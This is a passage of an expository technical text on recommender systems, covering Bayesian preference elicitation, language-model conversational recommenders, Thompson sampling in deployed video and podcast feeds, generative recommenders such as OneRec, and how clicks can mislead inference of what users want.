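A program can also ask about qualities, such as whether the user wants something funnier, and it can ask several questions before it recommends anything. Researchers call this *preference elicitation*. The whole sequence can be treated as a POMDP, an approach that *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces to a 2002 paper by Boutilier. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns a value to every item. The program's actions are questions and recommendations, and its observations are the answers. A question changes only the program's belief, not the catalogue or the user's taste. That makes the problem simpler than most POMDPs, in which actions also change the state of the world.

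Even so, planning a whole sequence of questions is usually impractical. With 100 candidate questions and five possible answers to each, there are 500 combinations for one question and 125 million for three. Most systems therefore choose the question with the highest value of information for the next recommendation and ignore later questions. Even this is slow with a large catalogue, since a million items form about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues avoid checking every pair by treating items as points in a continuous space. They adjust imaginary items until the question is as informative as possible, then replace each with the nearest real item.

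*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that shows the whole process. The system asks about "soft" attributes such as "funny" or "thought-provoking", which have no official list of qualifying films.

**The starting belief.** Two neural networks learn from past ratings. One turns each film into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the other produces a normal distribution over possible embeddings for each user. Multiplying a film's embedding and a user's embedding entry by entry and adding up the products predicts how much the user will like the film. A user's embedding determines the value of every film, so it serves as her goal θ. The distribution allows for differences in mood or circumstances between sessions, and it is the system's belief before the first question. The system gets this belief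 by training, using other people's ratings when it knows little about the user.

The system learns what "funny" means by comparing films that users have tagged "funny" with films they have given other tags. It fits a boundary between the two groups in the space of film embeddings. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents "funnier", and a film's position along that direction is its score for the attribute.

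**The user model.** The system can ask whether the user wants something more or less funny than the films on a slate, ask her to pick a film from the slate, or ask her to pick one and then say whether she would like something funnier. It assumes that she has an ideal film in mind, which need not be in the catalogue. For a question about attribute g, the first of the two user models in the paper is

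P("more" | φ) = Φ((g-score of her ideal film − average g-score of the slate) / σ)

where φ is her embedding, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the noise in her answers. When she picks a film, the system uses the exponential formula described above.

After each answer, the system uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the embeddings. Suppose two embeddings are equally likely, and the user's ideal film scores 0.5 above the slate's average for "funny" under one and 0.5 below it under the other. With σ at 0.25, the answer "funnier" raises the probability of the first embedding from 0.5 to Φ(2), or 0.98. If sparse tags add uncertainty about what "funny" means, bringing the combined spread to 1, the same answer raises the probability to only 0.69. The exact posterior is no longer a normal distribution, so the system approximates it by drawing samples.

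**The next question.** The system scores candidate questions by their value of information. Because the user may want to watch one of the films on the slate, it also gives credit for their expected value:

score = γ × information + (1 − γ) × expected value of the films on the slate

Viappiani and Boutilier's result covers only pure choice questions, so it does not remove this trade-off for questions about attributes. The trade-off was mild in Biyik and colleagues' first test, which used artificial data. Lower values of γ put better items on the slates and changed the accuracy of the final belief only modestly. They used γ = 0.5 from then on.

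The main tests compared ways of questioning users in a simulation with 25,000 users and 10,000 items. Each system asked 16 randomly chosen users 20 questions, with five items on each slate. Asking users to pick an item and then comment on an attribute worked best, followed by picking alone and then by attribute questions alone. Choosing questions by the value of information gave better recommendations than choosing the ones that most reduced uncertainty, because some uncertainty doesn't affect what to recommend.

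A second test used film ratings and tags from the website MovieLens. The combined questions improved the quality of the ranked recommendations by 10–20% over picking alone. Allowing for uncertainty about what tags mean also improved it by up to 10–20%. Random questions did fairly well in both tests, and in the simulation they did better than some methods that chose the slate one item at a time. Biyik and colleagues suggest that a varied slate may be informative however the system chooses it, especially early on, when its belief is poor.

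Simulated users gave all the answers in these tests. For MovieLens, the researchers treated the embeddings of people who had rated at least 50 films as their true tastes and generated the answers from them. This favours belief planning, because the simulated users answered according to the same kind of model that the system assumed. Biyik and colleagues say that tests with real people are still necessary. The tests also compared one way of asking with another, and did not include a single trained policy that read the conversation and chose its own questions.

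### What stated priorities leave open

Users often state a preference before anyone asks. Somebody who types "cheap and clean hotel" has ranked price first and cleanliness second. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, study how much such messages can reveal. In their model, the user has a weight for each quality, and an option's value to her is the weighted sum of its scores. She names her priorities one at a time, choosing each from the remaining qualities with probability proportional to exp(weight).

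These messages reveal only the differences between weights. Suppose hotel X scores 0.9 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and hotel Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. A guest with weights of 1 and 0 gets 0.9 from X and 0.5 from Y, so she should stay at X. A guest with weights of 3 and 2 gets 2.9 from X and 3.1 from Y, so she should stay at Y. The difference between the weights is 1 for both guests, and both put price first in 73% of their messages. A program that reads only the messages cannot tell the two guests apart, however many messages they send.

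Cao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns preferences only from such messages will, for some users, have a total loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their own algorithm estimates the differences between weights from the messages, and the overall level of the weights from the user's satisfaction with earlier choices. In theory, its losses over T rounds grow more slowly than those of earlier methods by a factor of √log T, which is about 3.7 after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

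The algorithm keeps a best estimate with a margin of error instead of a probability distribution over goals. It chooses the option with the highest value within that margin, so it can try options whose value is still uncertain. An agent can therefore explore efficiently without belief planning. However, the theorem assumes that the program can observe the user's satisfaction as a number after every choice. The impossibility result also depends on the user model, since a guest who wrote "I don't care how clean it is" would reveal more than a ranking does.

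### Language models that ask questions

A recommender based on a language model can hold an open conversation without a fixed menu of questions. It is usually a history-conditioned policy, since it reads the whole conversation and writes the next message. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such systems on film recommendation in *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems*. A second language model played the users, each with a profile of favourite genres, actors and directors. The systems found an acceptable film in 31–44% of conversations. They made the wrong choice between asking and recommending 44–57% of the time. Even when the user had made her preferences fully clear, they failed to find a suitable film in 20–25% of cases.

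Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, train a model to ask more useful questions by rewarding it for becoming less uncertain about what to recommend. At a given point in a conversation, they have the model write five separate lists of five films. If the lists largely agree, the model is fairly sure, and if they differ, it is not. The measure is the entropy of the films on the lists,

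H = −Σ_r p(r) · log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is film r's share of all the places, with higher places counting for more. Ignoring that weighting, 25 different films give an entropy of 4.64 bits, and the same five films on every list give 2.32 bits. The reward for a message is the entropy before it minus the entropy after the user's reply. In one example, two possible replies to a request for a comedy had similar scores for interactivity, 0.9 and 0.8, from a language model acting as judge. One reduced the entropy by 1.73 bits and the other by 0.73.

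The reward measures doubt about recommendations, so it gives little credit for learning facts that would not change them. But it does not estimate the user's goals or the value of a film to her, and it rewards confidence in the wrong film as much as confidence in the right one. A value-of-information calculation would distinguish the two if its user model were correct.

Bai and colleagues used the reward to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on conversations based on INSPIRED and ReDial, two collections written by paid workers. They generated pairs of possible messages and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher reward. For comparison, they trained it on the same pairs with the reward from an earlier system, CollabLLM, which combines whether the model finds the right film, a language model's rating of interactivity, and a small penalty for length. In each test,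 Claude Sonnet 4 played the user for at most five turns, working from one of the original conversations. The table shows how often the model recommended the right film and how many turns it took.

| Training | INSPIRED: found | INSPIRED: turns | ReDial: found | ReDial: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 3.37 | 25.4% | 2.94 |
| CollabLLM reward | 26.6% | 3.12 | 30.0% | 2.86 |
| Entropy, one turn | 27.9% | 3.07 | 31.6% | 2.75 |
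| Entropy, whole conversation | 27.0% | 3.05 | 32.8% | 2.74 |

Training with either reward produced most of the improvement. Using entropy added only 1.3 percentage points on INSPIRED, or about one of the 99 test conversations. The 2.8-point gain on ReDial, which has 1,036 test conversations, is more convincing. The entropy reward can be calculated without knowing the right film, which a real service would rarely know. In this experiment, however, Bai and colleagues used entropy to rescore conversations that had been generated with guidance from the CollabLLM reward, which does use the right film.

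The model also had to name films without a catalogue to search. Given an unfinished INSPIRED conversation, it listed the right film first only 1.6% of the time before training and 3.3% after training with the one-turn entropy reward. Bai and colleagues note that they did not test whether people found the conversations useful.

Zhang and colleagues address the same problem by planning during the conversation. Their system, DREAMS, turns what the user says into a structured record, so that "I am not a big fan of Spike Lee's style" becomes a dislike of that director. Before each message, a language model simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible action, such as asking about a director, asking why a recommendation failed or recommending a film. The system adds to an action's score for accepted recommendations and new information, and subtracts a penalty for each turn.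 To make a recommendation, it searches the catalogue with the structured record instead of the raw conversation.

DREAMS improved recommendation accuracy by an average of 7.43% over existing systems. The tests mostly used simulated users, but the researchers also ran a human evaluation. DREAMS plans several turns ahead from a single record of the user's likes and dislikes rather than a set of weighted alternatives. If that record is wrong, the conversations it simulates start from the same mistake until the user rejects a recommendation and prompts a correction.

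### An explicit Bayesian assistant as a teacher

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model's guesses with what it should have inferred from the evidence, which neither of these studies does. It uses a small flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one, then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, and her weights stay the same throughout. With at most 5⁴ = 625 combinations, a program can list every possible goal, update their probabilities exactly after each round and recommend the flight with the highest expected value. This Bayesian assistant is the standard for judging the language models.

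The study trained one copy of a language model to imitate the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and another to predict the user's actual choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) retested these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, using mainly versions of Gemma-2 9B, a 2024 language model that is small by current standards. The copy trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with them 84% of the time, and the copy trained on users' choices agreed with them 69% of the time. The model with neither kind of training agreed close to one-third of the time, about the same as random guessing. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without such training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everybody wants the cheapest flight, which may explain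 this result.

The right answers make worse training data than the Bayesian assistant's guesses, probably because the early rounds contain too little evidence to identify the user's favourite flight. Training on her actual choice then pushes the model towards an answer it could not have inferred, while the assistant's recommendation always follows from the evidence so far. However, measuring agreement with that assistant favours the model that learned to copy it. The figures of 84% and 69% measure how well each model imitates good inference, not how often it recommends the flight the user wants.

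Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the Bayesian assistant's belief from a language model's internal activity. The probes worked best on the model that had learned from the assistant, less well on the one that had learned from actual choices, and not at all on the untrained model. The researchers then fed these predicted beliefs into the assistant's decision rule. The Bayesian-trained model recommended flights about as well as its internal beliefs allowed, while the other trained model had information about the user that it did not use. Transferring beliefs from the first model to the second improved the second model's recommendations, but not to the level of the first.

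The two trained models also made different mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the assistant's last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on actual choices. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires. Replacing three of the user's choices with random ones reduced both models' agreement with the assistant.

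The users in these experiments are formulas that always choose the flight with the highest score, except when their choices are deliberately random. For such users, running the explicit assistant directly would take less computation and be more accurate than training a language model to imitate it. A language model becomes useful when people describe their wishes in their own words and nobody can list all the goals they might have. Training still needs an explicit list of goals for the practice problems, but the finished recommender is a single history-conditioned policy that runs without one.

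## Live feeds: sampling from a belief or running one ranking policy

People open a video app, swipe and leave, so the service has little chance to ask them questions and learns about them mainly from what they watch. Every recommendation is also an experiment, and designers choose how much to experiment. With Thompson sampling, the program draws one hypothesis from its belief, acts as if it were true and then updates the belief. The main alternative is a single large network that takes a viewer's history as input and outputs the next videos.

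### Thompson sampling with two videos

Suppose a service can show either an old video, which half of its thousands of viewers finished, or a new one that nobody has seen. Based on similar videos, the service estimates a probability of 0.3 that the new one is a hit, which 70% of viewers would finish, and 0.7 that it is a dud, which 30% would finish. The new video's expected completion rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

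A ranker that always picks the higher expected rate shows everyone the old video. It gets no evidence about the new one and never changes course, even if the new video is a hit. Thompson sampling repeats three steps for each viewer:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the belief: "hit" with probability 0.3 or "dud" with probability 0.7.
2. Show the video that would be better if the draw were true. A hit beats the old video and a dud does not.
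3. If the new video was shown, note whether the viewer finished it and apply Bayes' rule.

The first viewer therefore has a 30% chance of seeing the new video. If she finishes it, the products for "hit" and "dud" are both 0.21, and the probability of a hit rises to 0.5. If she gives up, the products are 0.09 and 0.49, and the probability of a hit falls to about 0.16. The next viewer's chance of seeing the new video equals this updated probability.

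The probability that the service shows a video thus equals the probability, under its current belief, that the video is the best one. Exploration fades as evidence accumulates, without a set schedule. One random draw replaces the look-ahead in a full value-of-information calculation, because an uncertain belief produces varied draws, which produce evidence.

Thompson sampling at first shows the new video 30% of the time. Each showing lowers the expected completion rate by 0.08, so the average loss is 0.024 per view. Always showing the old video loses 0.2 per view if the new one is a hit, which is an expected loss of 0.06 on every view for as long as both videos are available. With millions of viewers, exploring is clearly worthwhile. But Thompson sampling takes no account of how many decisions remain, so it would still show the new video 30% of the time with only one viewer left, when exploring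 is no longer worthwhile.

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) compares Thompson sampling with cruder methods, such as showing a random item some fixed share of the time. The measure is regret, the reward lost relative to always making the best choice. In simple problems, the cruder methods' regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, T, while Thompson sampling can keep regret on the order of √T. Going from 10,000 recommendations to a million multiplies T by 100 but √T by only 10.

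### Doubt about a video and doubt about a viewer

The unknown in this example is a property of the video. It is the same for every viewer, so each response helps the service choose for later viewers. What a particular viewer wants this evening is a separate unknown, and only this one is a goal in the sense of θ. It may be different tomorrow, and the service learns about it mostly from her own behaviour.

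Sampling suits the first kind of doubt better. It works poorly for the film subscriber from the first section, who wants a cheerful film with probability 0.6 and a short one with probability 0.4. A program that samples her goal shows the musical 60% of the time and the bleak drama 40% of the time. It never shows the comedy, because that isn't the best film for either goal. The average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whereas the comedy would score 0.76. She alone also gets all the poor recommendations made while the program learns, and what it learns may be useless by the next evening.

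Deployed systems that keep an explicit belief mostly track uncertainty about content. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, checked this in a Google short-video service with billions of users. Their model's uncertainty had a rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, of −0.35 with a video's age, −0.26 with its popularity and 0.02 with how active the viewer had been. Uncertainty was therefore higher for new and obscure videos, but about the same for active and inactive viewers. A second estimate, which used several copies of the model and took more computation, gave a similar pattern.

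### Trying out new videos

Large recommenders usually have a retrieval stage, which picks some hundreds of candidates from a huge catalogue, and a ranking stage, which puts them in order. Jeon and colleagues applied Thompson sampling to retrieval on Facebook Reels, for videos that had been shown fewer than 10,000 times. There is little evidence about such videos, since only about 1% of recommendations on the service get a like.

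Their method adds a small network, the epinet, to an ordinary one:

score(x, z) = base(x) + epinet(x, z)

Here x describes the viewer and the video, and z is a list of five random numbers. Using the same z for every video gives one consistent set of scores, which acts as a single hypothesis, and a new z gives another. Part of the epinet is a random network that training never alters, so the hypotheses start out different. Training adjusts the rest of the epinet to fit viewers' responses.

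The live test ran for five days with about 12 million users in each arm. The epinet arm gave new videos 17% more impressions, with the largest increases for those shown least. Likes per impression also rose, again mostly for the least-shown videos, as did the share of views that reached the end. The improvement in "watch score", a measure of whether people watched long enough, was less certain, although the epinet had been trained on that signal.

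It is hard to say how much of this came from sampling. The control arm ranked videos by fixed scores and lacked the additional base network, so the treatment had a bigger model as well as a random draw. Both arms retrained every hour on data pooled from many parts of Facebook's system, and very little of that data came from the epinet. Jeon and colleagues argue that the users' representations differed enough for the epinet's own data to matter anyway.

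Su and colleagues changed less. They kept Google's ranking network and put a distribution over the weights of its last layer. For each viewer and video, the network computes a list of 128 numbers, φ. The score is then a random draw from a normal distribution with

mean = φᵀβ and variance = σ² · φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

where β holds the last layer's weights, σ² is the noise and Σ adds up φφᵀ over past observations. The variance is small if the log contains many similar cases. If φ were the single number 1, then Σ would be roughly the number of observations, and a hundred of them would shrink the variance to σ²/100.

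Each arm received 0.3% of traffic for six weeks. Sampling increased positive interactions with new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. It also increased the number of topics that people responded to by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users, which Google predicts from surveys, also rose. Because both arms used the same ranking network, this is better evidence for sampling than Facebook's result.

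An ordinary test of this kind misses part of the benefit, because when one arm discovers a good video, the other can recommend it too. Su and colleagues therefore also ran tests that split the catalogue along with the users, so that 5% of the users explored 5% of the videos. They counted the videos that earned more than 100 positive interactions within a week, after the exploration system had stopped promoting them. Sampling raised this number by 5.33%.

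Reserving places in the feed for new and little-watched videos had a much larger effect. Over three months, it increased the number of videos that passed thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million positive interactions by about 50%. The reserved places probably gave new videos far more exposure than sampling did, so the comparison doesn't show that they are the better method. But they involved no probability distribution, which shows that a service can explore without Bayesian methods.

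Google's most revealing experiment separated collecting data from using it. One system collected data by Thompson sampling, using five versions of the model's final layers to estimate uncertainty, while another always showed the videos with the best scores. The researchers then trained a model on each log and served both without any exploration. Over three months, the model trained on the sampled data satisfied users more, and its lead grew. The finished ranker could choose videos without a belief because its training data already reflected the sampling.

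### A prior from earlier podcasts

Spotify had to wait longer for its evidence. Its home page has a row of podcasts that are new to the listener, and the company wants to fill it with shows people will keep returning to. To measure this, it counts the days on which someone plays a show during the 60 days after discovering it, so a show released last week can't yet have a 60-day record.

Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, fill the gap with a prior learned from older shows. In a version with a single number, the estimate for a new show is

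estimate = (m/s² + n·ȳ/v) / (1/s² + n/v)

where m is the average for past shows, s² the variance between shows, v the variance between listeners to the same show, n the number of listeners so far and ȳ their average. Suppose past shows average 6 active days, s² is 4 and v is 100. If the first 25 listeners average 10 days, the estimate is 8. If 100 listeners average 10 days, it is 9.2. The actual model treats the 60 days as 60 related quantities, so listening in the first week already changes the forecast for the second month.

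The researchers fitted the prior to a sample of 200 shows, which typically had thousands of listeners each. In simulations based on real listening records, the forecasts were fairly accurate after ten days. With an uninformative prior and noise estimate instead, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days for complete results. A large service constantly launches new shows and can treat each one as another draw from a population it knows well.

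In a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users, both arms ranked podcasts by the probability that a listener would try the show, multiplied by the number of active days expected if they did. The control arm learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows a standard value, while the treatment arm used the Bayesian estimate. For recent releases, discoveries per impression rose by nearly 30%, and active days per impression by more than 50%. Across all shows, active days per impression rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. The number of recommendations hardly changed, so the gain came from choosing different shows or different listeners for them. Spotify has since put the method into production.

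The live system ranked shows by the mean of the belief and never explored on purpose, so despite the paper's title it did no Thompson sampling. Only the algorithm in the theory and the simulations draws from the belief. By the average-reward result, ranking without exploration requires only the mean. The variances matter earlier, in calculating how far data from 25 listeners should move the estimate. The belief is only about the show. The program multiplies this uncertain description of the show by a description of the listener's taste that it treats as known.

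### One policy that reads the whole history

YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, now mainly of historical interest, was a single policy trained to raise the probability of recommendations that had led to high reward. Its training data came from older recommenders with their own biases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items in which item i earns reward i, but the old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. A policy trained directly on this system's log favours the middle items. Its probabilities are proportional to i × (11 − i), so items 5 and 6 get about 14% each and the best item gets less than 5%.

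The remedy is to weight each logged recommendation by the ratio

π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

where π is the new policy, π_b the old one, a the recommendation and x what the system knew at the time. With this correction, the simulated policy finds the best item. A further adjustment suits services that show several items, because it keeps some probability on the runner-up. YouTube added the corrections one after the other in live tests, with each version serving as the control for the next, so the reported gains do not simply add up.

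*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the idea to whole sessions by multiplying the ratios from successive steps. The product can grow so large that one session outweighs the others. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations, that session gets a weight of 1,024.

Generative recommenders replace most of the staged pipeline with one network. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has published the most detailed results. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that gives each video three code numbers, from coarse to fine, so that similar videos share their first codes. The network recommends a video by generating its three codes in order, much as a language model generates words.

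The network reads basic facts about the viewer, such as age and gender, along with her 20 most recent videos, 256 videos she responded to strongly, and a lifetime record of up to 100,000 videos. The lifetime record is too long to process directly, so the program groups similar videos, keeps a representative of each group, and compresses up to 2,000 of these representatives into 128 lists of numbers.

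This input lets one set of weights serve people with different and changing tastes. If someone who has watched cooking videos for years spends tonight on football, her lifetime record stays almost the same but her 20 latest videos do not, and the output can shift within minutes. Probability theory explains why such a network can allow for several goals without listing them:

P(video | history) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · P(video | θ, history)

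A network that predicts the next video well must approximate the left-hand side, which already averages over the viewer's possible goals. As in the earlier slate examples, you can't tell from this average which videos suit the same goal, so a list of the most probable videos can include nothing for a less likely goal.

Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of traffic for a week in its main app and in a lighter version called Kuaishou Lite. On its own, the trained policy roughly matched the old multi-stage system on time in the app (+0.01% in the main app and +0.06% in Lite), but likes fell by 2.00% and 2.64%. When a second model, which predicts how viewers will respond, chose among the policy's candidates, time in the app rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and likes, follows and comments all increased. Kuaishou counts even a 0.1% change as statistically significant. These metrics measure engagement, which can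 be a poor guide to what people want.

So the successful version was a policy plus a selection step at request time. That step compares videos by predicted response, without reasoning about alternative goals. Training can replace some of this selection. In another of Kuaishou's tests, reinforcement learning improved time in the app by 0.49 percentage points when the policy proposed 32 candidates, but by only 0.09 points when it proposed 512, because the version without reinforcement learning usually had a good video among that many candidates.

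Later versions improved on this baseline. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) learns from real viewers' responses as well as from a model of them, and reports that time spent in the two apps rose by another 0.47% and 0.74%. *PIT* (2026) personalises the codes for videos and reports better results than OneRec-V2, its production baseline, in two parts of Kuaishou over 24 days. *PROMISE* (2026) uses more computation for each request. Its control arm extends the most probable partial codes, while its treatment arm guides the search with an additional model that judges partial codes. In a seven-day test with about 20 million users per arm in each app, the treatment raised total time in the apps by 0.12% and 0.13%.

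*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (July 2026) reported a seven-day test on Kwai, the company's service in Brazil. The control used one decoder, the part of the network that writes the codes. The treatment added three more, for watch time, sharing and new content, and gave each a fixed quota of candidates. Usage time per device rose by 0.37%, the number of users returning after a week by 0.19% and the measure for new content by 2.09%. The design resembles a weighted list of goals, but the goals are the platform's and the weights do not change with evidence about the viewer. The separate quota for new content suggests that a single policy trained on past behaviour still needs help to recommend new videos.

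### Time and computing cost per request

Kuaishou's recommender handles more than 400,000 requests a second and must answer each in under half a second. Thompson sampling fits these limits easily. Google's version needs about 16,000 multiplications (128 × 128) per candidate to find the variance. It inverts the matrix Σ, the step that takes the most computation, once per training run instead of once per request. Jeon and colleagues ruled out the obvious way to represent uncertainty on Facebook, running about a hundred copies of the model, because it would take too much computation. The epinet needs one small extra network and one draw.

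Planning ahead takes far more computation. Scoring 500 candidates takes 500 evaluations. Looking one step further, with two possible responses to each video and 500 candidates after each response, takes 500,000. Repeating this for ten possible goals takes five million, or two trillion a second at Kuaishou's traffic. A designer could prune the branches, but would have to prune severely. Keeping ten goals without looking ahead takes at most ten times as much computation as ordinary scoring, and much less if only the last layer depends on the goal. So the time limit rules out deep search, but it doesn't explain why feeds lack a belief about the viewer's current goal.

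Processing a long history also takes computation. In the first OneRec, 97.66% of the computation went into processing the viewer's context and only 2.34% into generating the codes. The second version cut total computation by 94% by simplifying how the network uses that context. Kuaishou puts the running cost of the original OneRec at 10.6% of the old pipeline's, partly because the old one used more than half its serving resources to move and store data. An explicit belief could take even less computation to update, since it summarises the past in a few numbers, but somebody would have to choose the goals and keep the user model accurate for hundreds of millions of people.

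### What the live tests compare

It would be a mistake to set Facebook's 17% beside Kuaishou's 0.54% and declare a winner. The first is a change in impressions for new videos from one part of the system, and the second is a change in all the time people spend in an app. The arms were also built to answer different questions:

| Test | Treatment | Control | Explicit belief about |
|---|---|---|---|
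| Jeon and colleagues, Facebook | Sampled scores, with an added network | Fixed scores, without that network | New videos |
| Su and colleagues, Google | Ranking network with sampled scores | Same network with fixed scores | Mainly new and obscure videos |
| Zhang and colleagues, Spotify | Estimates from partial listening records | Estimates from records at least 60 days old | Podcasts |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, Kuaishou | One policy plus a selection model | Multi-stage pipeline | Nothing |
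| *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, Kwai | Four decoders with quotas | One decoder | Nothing |

None of these tests compares belief planning with a history-conditioned policy, let alone one of equal size. *OneRec* (2025) reported that in Kuaishou's first published test, on 1% of traffic, increasing the model from 0.1 billion to 1 billion parameters raised the gain in watch time from 0.57% to 1.21%. The extra parameters in an added network can therefore produce an improvement that looks like a benefit of reasoning about uncertainty. Employees of the companies involved took part in all of these studies, and outsiders cannot rerun them.

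The tests support using beliefs in feeds more narrowly, to learn about videos and podcasts. There, a bad recommendation wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time, one person's response improves the choice for millions of others, and past content supplies a good prior. To work out what a viewer wants at the moment, the deployed systems described here rely on a trained network and her recent history.

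A direct test would give both arms the same network, training data and amount of computation per request. Only one arm would also keep a distribution over the viewer's current goals and use it to choose videos. Like Google's experiment, the test would have to run for months and give each arm a separate catalogue, so that neither benefits from the other's discoveries. It would also need a measure of success other than viewing time, which might favour whichever system is better at keeping people watching.

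## When clicks mislead and recommendations change tastes

A recommender observes its users thousands of times, but mostly through their clicks and viewing times. People click on things they later wish they had skipped, so the recommender can infer the wrong goal from them. What people watch also changes what they like, so the goal itself can change. Thousands of observations are therefore a weaker reason than they seem for keeping a belief about what each user wants.

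### How a belief settles on the wrong goal

Suppose a news app models a reader as wanting either to be informed or to read gossip, with an initial probability of 0.9 that she wants to be informed. On each visit it shows her one serious report and one gossip item, and she clicks one of them. The app's user model treats clicks as deliberate choices with occasional slips. In this model, a reader who wants gossip clicks the gossip item 80% of the time, and a reader who wants to be informed clicks it 30% of the time.

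In fact she wants to be informed, but she opens the app when she is tired and clicks the gossip 60% of the time. Six gossip clicks and four clicks on reports multiply the odds on "gossip" by

(0.8/0.3)⁶ × (0.2/0.7)⁴ ≈ 2.4

The odds start at 1 to 9. After 50 choices in this proportion, the app gives "gossip" a probability of 90%, and after 100 choices 99.9%. The right goal was on the list and began as the more probable one, so the whole error comes from the user model, and more data makes it worse. If the model had used the true figure of 60% for a reader who wants to be informed, the same ten clicks would have multiplied the odds by about 0.35. After 50 choices, the app would have given the right goal a probability of more than 99.9%.

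The app can't learn that figure from clicks alone, because a reader who loves gossip and one who merely gives in to the temptation to read it may click in the same proportions. Milli's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), proves a version of this for an economic model of temptation in which a person first chooses a menu and later picks an item from it while tempted. An observer who treats the later picks as rational cannot recover what the person wanted beforehand.

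Choices between menus reveal temptation. If a user would rather have only the report than both the report and the gossip, the gossip tempts her. If she also considers having both no better than having only the gossip, she expects to give in. Milli's algorithm learns such preferences approximately, using on the order of n log n comparisons for n items, or roughly 660 for 100 items if we ignore constants. The method assumes that people foresee their own temptations. Muting a gossip account is a choice between menus, so a feed could give it more weight than a click.

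A better user model still doesn't help if the program lacks the right measurements. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that Facebook measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. Without a measure of regret, no goal on the program's list can depend on it. He added that companies take a long time to discover such side effects and to build measures of them into their systems. He also knew people who avoid clicking on some posts because a click would bring more of the same. A program that treats a missing click as a lack of interest would get their interests wrong too.

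None of this is a reason to prefer a single network trained to maximise clicks, which would learn to show the tired reader gossip whether or not she wanted it. An explicit user model at least lets designers represent the difference between what users click and what they want, though designers still have to find out how large that difference is.

### Feeds that people choose for themselves

Recent studies suggest that the difference can be large. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults curated themselves with a feed that maximised engagement, all drawn from the same content. The curated feeds overlapped with the engagement feed significantly less than random feeds did. If engagement were only a noisy sign of what people want, the curated feeds should have resembled the engagement feed more than random feeds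 did. The curated feeds contained a similar amount of politically opposing content, so following stated preferences did not create an echo chamber. However, people may curate for the reader they would like to be, so we cannot tell from the gap alone which feed would serve them better.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared the resulting feeds with a baseline. Those whose preferences came from an interview preferred their own feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference 23% of the time. Those who set their preferences through a structured manual procedure preferred their own feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, with no statistically reliable difference. Asking people for their preferences can therefore improve a feed, but the method matters, and even interviewed participants preferred the baseline more than a quarter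 of the time.

### Anchoring on one deliberate signal

Interviews take time, so Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt looked for evidence that users already provide. On Twitter, users could click "See less often" on a notification. The researchers assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value, and used this signal to interpret all the other signals.

Suppose, for example, that users choose "See less often" for 2% of all the notifications they click, and for 5% of the clicked notifications they don't value. Since they never choose it for notifications they value, they must not value 0.02/0.05, or 40%, of the notifications they click. The probability that they value a clicked notification is therefore 0.6.

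Nobody can observe the 5% directly, so Milli estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications its algorithm chose. Milli assumed that none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones had value. The model also needed a network of dependencies between actions. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to it.

The researchers fitted the model to three days of interactions with push notifications. If the probability that a user valued a notification started at 0.5, a click raised it to 0.65, a reply to 0.93 and a retweet to 0.96. The probability also depended on context. Heavy use of the app after a user opened a notification from her phone's home screen raised it to 0.91, but heavy use after a click inside the app raised it to only 0.64, since she was already using the app.

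These results depend on the assumed network. People often look at a notification before they reject it, so a click makes "See less often" more likely. When Milli left out this link, a click lowered the probability of value from 0.5 to 0.32, and most other actions also lowered it. In the made-up example, that mistake is like using the average rate of 2.5% for all unvalued notifications instead of the 5% rate for those that users clicked, which would imply that 80% of the clicked notifications had no value. Milli checked whether the model's conclusions were plausible but did not compare them with users' own judgments. The model also estimates the value of only one notification at a time, so it does not identify the user's wider goal.

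### Inferring a bias together with the goal

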